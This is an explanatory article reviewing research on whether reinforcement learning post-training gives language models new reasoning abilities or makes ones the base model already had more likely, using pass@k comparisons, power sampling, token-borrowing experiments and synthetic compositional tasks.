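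The best evidence that an ability is absent comes from the training text, if the tester can see it. A model trained on no Welsh could not have learned Welsh vocabulary, except for words that resemble those in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues had this kind of evidence because they filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data. Their models also scored low on tests of the subject and relearned it slowly. Outsiders can't see the training text of most models, so they can only report how many samples, prompts and demonstrations they tried without success.

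## Does later training add abilities or bring out those already there?

Reinforcement learning can double a base model's score on competition mathematics. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have been able to solve them all along but seldom did so on the first attempt. In the second case, a base model's ordinary score badly understates what pre-training taught it.

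In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, developers give the model a problem with a known answer and sample several responses, say eight. A program scores each response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes the tokens of right responses more probable and those of wrong ones less probable, and repeats this over thousands of problems. The most common method, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average of its group, so eight wrong responses give training no information about what to change. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight contain a success. If it solves a problem 0.01% of the time, fewer than one group in a thousand does. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from responses the base model can already produce, and the dispute is about how far beyond them it can take the model.

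### More attempts for the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL, giving both the same large number of attempts. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The base models received no solved examples, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

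The RL-trained models clearly outperformed the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

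An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Half of the problems in a test are easy and half are hard, and these are the chances of solving them:

| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Test average, one attempt | Test average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made the successful approach to easy problems dominant, and the rare approach that worked on hard ones has disappeared.

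A model given many attempts can guess a right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, it had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one response contained correct reasoning. On AIME 2024, the same was true of five problems out of six, excluding one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the general result, although six competition problems is a very small sample.

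They also checked how probable the RL-trained model's solutions were under its base model, and found that they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write. This check used only two problems, with 16 responses each. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RL can achieve, and that RL falls far short of it. With all six RL algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

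By contrast, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, consistently raised its pass@k above the base model's, even with many attempts. Such solutions can contain methods that the smaller model would hardly ever produce, whereas in RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model trains only on its own solutions.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average, and 16 samples were enough for 91% of the problems. Greedy decoding happened to fail on these problems, so the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

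Some of the improvement after RL also comes from better formatting. In another experiment, Du and colleagues briefly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through other post-training, with RL. The share of responses with a correct answer in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share with a correct answer in any format changed much less. More lenient grading would have produced most of that gain without any training. Another 2,000 training steps raised the share with a correct answer in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that longer RL also improves reasoning.

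The question also arises for instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions with good responses. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models and compared their scores with those of base models given solved examples in the prompt. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as the base models. The researchers conclude that pre-training data limits both kinds of model. This correlation is weak evidence for a limit, however, because the scores would also correlate if tuning added some ability on every task.

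### Sampling more probable responses

If RL only makes good responses more probable, a different way of sampling the base model might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power (4 in the paper) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This favours responses that are already probable under the base model.

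Lowering the temperature sounds like the same thing, but it sharpens each token's probabilities separately, without regard to what comes later. Suppose a model can write only three responses. One starts with "First" and two start with "So":

| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First", then a careful solution | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| "So", then one wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
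| "So", then another wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

"So" is the more probable first token, with a probability of 0.6, and a low temperature makes it even more likely to be chosen. Power sampling compares whole responses, so it favours "First", which begins the most probable response.

Nobody can compute the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a draft, picks a random position in it and has the model rewrite everything from there. It compares the probabilities of the two versions, each raised to the power 4, and corrects for how likely the model was to turn each version into the other. The program always keeps the new version if it scores higher, and sometimes keeps it if it scores lower. It builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block. On MATH-500, this uses nearly nine times as many tokens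 as ordinary sampling.

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. The RL version had trained only on mathematics:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from RL, and with repeated attempts it solved more problems than the RL-trained model. But a low temperature alone recovered 67%, so most of the apparent gain from RL depends on comparing the RL-trained model with a base model sampled unfavourably. The same base model could also recite more than half of the problems in MATH-500. If it had memorised solutions as well, they would have a high probability, and power sampling would tend to find them.

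### Borrowing four per cent of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems, together with several other explanations of what RL does. They used all 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025 and a model with 4 billion weights, Qwen3-4B-Base. RL raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They measured what share of this gain each change to the base model's sampling could recover:

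(pass@1 with the change − 10.0) / (19.3 − 10.0)

Power sampling brought no consistent gain. It scored 9.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and 13.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.6%. Greedy decoding did about as well on AIME 2025, with 13.3%. The share of responses that contained no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, perhaps because the method works less well on long responses. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 8,192 tokens, and a higher limit or more rewrites might have helped.

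On MATH-500, power sampling did help, but by only 2.4 points, compared with 13.3 for RL. Karan and Du found a much larger gain from power sampling. Zhang and colleagues used a different model, and they did their ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline already had some of the benefit of a low temperature.

The most successful method combined the two models. At each step, the program compared the tokens that the two models ranked most likely given the text so far. If the tokens matched, it sampled the next token from the base model. If they differed, it took the next token from the RL-trained model. They differed at about 4% of positions, so the base model generated the other 96% of the text. Pass@1 rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval 77 to 109%).

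The borrowed tokens had a large effect on the text around them. Responses grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, almost as long as those of the RL-trained model. Every response also started with "Alright", as the RL-trained model's usually did. Since two opening tokens had nearly doubled Olmo 3's score on MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from this word alone. The table gives the results, in per cent:

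| Change to the base model's sampling | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 | 35 |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 | 51 |
| Use the RL-trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 | 90.5 |
| RL-trained model by itself | 19.3 | 40.0 | 100 |

Starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, so the 35% figure is rather uncertain. Comparing the third and fourth rows is more informative. In both, the program no longer samples randomly where the models disagree, so the 3.7-point difference comes from which token it uses.

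Researchers have often suggested that RL teaches models to stop and check their work. The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. In one successful response, the base model calculated a total of 809, and a borrowed "Wait" led it to check whether it had counted anything twice. But when a program inserted "Wait" wherever the base model began a new heading right after a formula, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found that three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words and only about 3% were openings, pauses or similar cues.

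The base model wrote 96% of the text, but that doesn't mean it already had nearly all of the ability. A weak chess player who lets a grandmaster choose two moves in a game of fifty may win, but might not have been able to find those two moves alone. The experiment shows where in the text the RL-trained model's advantage lies, but the program had to consult that model at every step to get that advantage.

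The base model's chance of finding such a solution by itself depends on how many of the borrowed tokens were decisive. A typical response contained about 250 borrowed tokens. If only five were decisive, and the base model would have chosen each with probability 0.3, it would get all five right about once in 400 attempts, so a few hundred samples might well include a success. If 20 were decisive, it would get them all right about once in 30 billion attempts. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many were decisive, and they state that their results don't show that RL creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

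Their experiment does weaken one argument for the opposite view. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the RL-trained model solved almost the same share, as Yue and colleagues would expect:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| RL-trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The combination solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the RL-trained model (interval 0.8 to 11.0). Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining them within a response. RL had evidently taught the model choices that help on hard problems, even though its own responses had become too similar to benefit from many attempts. The combination's 5.9-point lead over the base model was not statistically significant, and with 256 attempts,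 some of the right answers may be lucky guesses.

### New combinations of known skills

Nobody knows which methods for solving ordinary mathematics problems the base model encountered in pre-training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat its last letter, so applying both turns "abc" into "cbaa". They first taught a model the individual functions by next-token training, then used RL on problems that required two functions in a row.

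The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen in training, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already had that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up at large k only on tasks where they already do well, and that earlier studies had mostly used such tasks.

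Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something similar with a small transformer that they had pre-trained on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After RL, it solved problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more samples. They compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which samples responses and trains the model on the correct ones. Like RL, rejection fine-tuning learns from the model's own successes, but it improved the model early on and then stopped helping.

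Other experiments show that models don't automatically learn to combine skills they have learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both skills. This is compatible with the string experiment, where Yuan and colleagues' model also failed to combine functions when RL had covered only single ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for models to learn the combinations.

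*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues. Its models worked on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Some had learned from two-part chains before RL, and RL then extended their skill to chains of three to five parts. The others had learned the same types of problem only one at a time. RL on the long chains didn't improve them at all, although it gave them the same kind of practice in combining skills that had worked with strings.

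Problem difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue, whose controlled study found that models needed a little pre-training on a setting before RL could help there, also varied the length of the problems. They pre-trained models on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied RL to problems from different length ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

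On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the training problems. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, a few of which the base model could already solve. This training improved performance even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, almost none of which the base model could solve. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations was much less effective. RL therefore seems to raise pass@128 only when pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but the base model can sometimes solve them.

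### Whole solutions and their parts

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do on the task in question. Qu proposes measuring two things before RL begins:

- **Support for full solutions:** how often the model produces a complete correct solution within an affordable number of samples. Pass@k with a large k is an estimate of this.
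- **Coverage of the component skills:** how reliably the model carries out each step when the prompt states what to do and supplies the result of the previous step. The score is that of the weakest component, since one unreliable step can spoil a solution.

If the model has the components and already produces whole solutions often, RL only has to make those solutions more frequent, and most of the gain should appear at pass@1. Qu calls this amplification. If the model has the components but almost never produces a whole solution, the task is composition-limited. RL may then teach the model to combine them, but only if the model occasionally succeeds and can be rewarded. If the model also lacks components, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model needs more mid-training or fine-tuning before RL.

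Qu tested this on a task with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Suppose the problem is to apply F, G and F to 47291:

1. F gives 72914.
2. G turns the 7 into 0, because 7 + 3 is 10, and gives 02914.
3. F gives 29140.

To measure coverage, a tester would give the model 72914, ask for G and check that it answers 02914, then test F the same way. To measure support, the tester would give only 47291 and the list of operations, and count how often all three intermediate results are correct. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps and measuring how often it completes the rest. If the model fails from 47291 but succeeds from 02914, it can do the last step but has trouble chaining the steps together.

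Qu gave three small models different earlier training, then applied the same RL to all of them. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems, in per cent:

| Earlier training | F alone | G alone | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 97 | 0 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| F and G | 100 | 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
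| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 100 | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 100 | 100 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

RL did not help the model that had learned only F, because it lacked a component. The model that had learned F and G separately could do both perfectly but never combined them in 9,600 attempts, and RL did not help it either. With 100 combined examples, it succeeded occasionally, and RL then raised both pass@1 and pass@64. With 300, it solved most problems before RL, so RL mainly made it more reliable.

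This may explain why the experiments on combining skills disagree. The models in *Select and Improve* that had never seen a chain may have produced no successes for RL to reward, while the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment may have produced a few. Qu's results for another model, Gemma-3-1B, show that very few successes can be enough. After training on F and G separately, it too solved none of the new problems before RL, but RL raised its average pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu checked the training logs and found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, so a test with 9,600 attempts could easily have found no successes.

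The evidence for measuring component skills is weaker. The model that had learned F and then seen 300 combined examples still scored zero on G alone, so Qu's second measure would count the component as missing. But the model sometimes used G correctly within a longer solution, and RL improved it. It probably failed on G alone because the form of the question was unfamiliar, as it had seen G only in combinations. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that component scores predict anything beyond what support for full solutions predicts. The components are also much harder to identify in real mathematics.

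### How many attempts count

Qu's first measure depends on how many samples it is practical to draw. Li and Liu (2026) base their definition on this limit in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They call the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a practical budget its accessible support. Training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour already in that set more probable, and creates one if it adds a new behaviour to the set.

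They start from a common version of RL that penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of such training is

q(response) = p₀(response) × e^(R/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of a right answer then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model was right once in a thousand attempts, the trained model is right 96% of the time, but if it was right once in a million, the trained model is right only about 2% of the time.

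A jump from 0.1% to 96% would look like a new ability to anyone who gave the model only one attempt, although training has only reweighted responses the base model could already write. However, the formula leaves out the search for a correct response to reinforce. Some developers also drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did when they compared algorithms, which lets the model move further from the base model.

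Li and Liu think RL can help create capabilities when something else extends the range of solutions the model can find, such as a search through partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply new information. Fine-tuning on examples can also help if they come from a better source than the model itself, as they did when DeepSeek-R1 supplied the solutions. Li and Liu think the source of the successful responses matters more than whether the method is RL or fine-tuning.

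Whether RL seems to create an ability or elicit it depends on how many attempts the tester gives the base model. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who takes 100 samples will almost certainly decide that RL created the ability, while one who takes 100,000 will decide that RL elicited it. This can make the answer seem arbitrary, but any definition of a capability needs a limit on attempts. Without one, even an untrained network could solve every problem by chance, and no training could ever add an ability. If only the first attempt counted, every improvement in the score would be a new ability.

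The budget matters little for the 29 GSM8K problems, because the base model solved them in almost a quarter of its attempts. It matters a great deal for Gemma and the digit strings. Before RL, finding a few correct solutions would have taken tens of thousands of samples and a program to check them. After RL, nearly half of single attempts were correct. By Li and Liu's definition, RL created this ability if the budget is a thousand attempts, but elicited it if the budget is a million.
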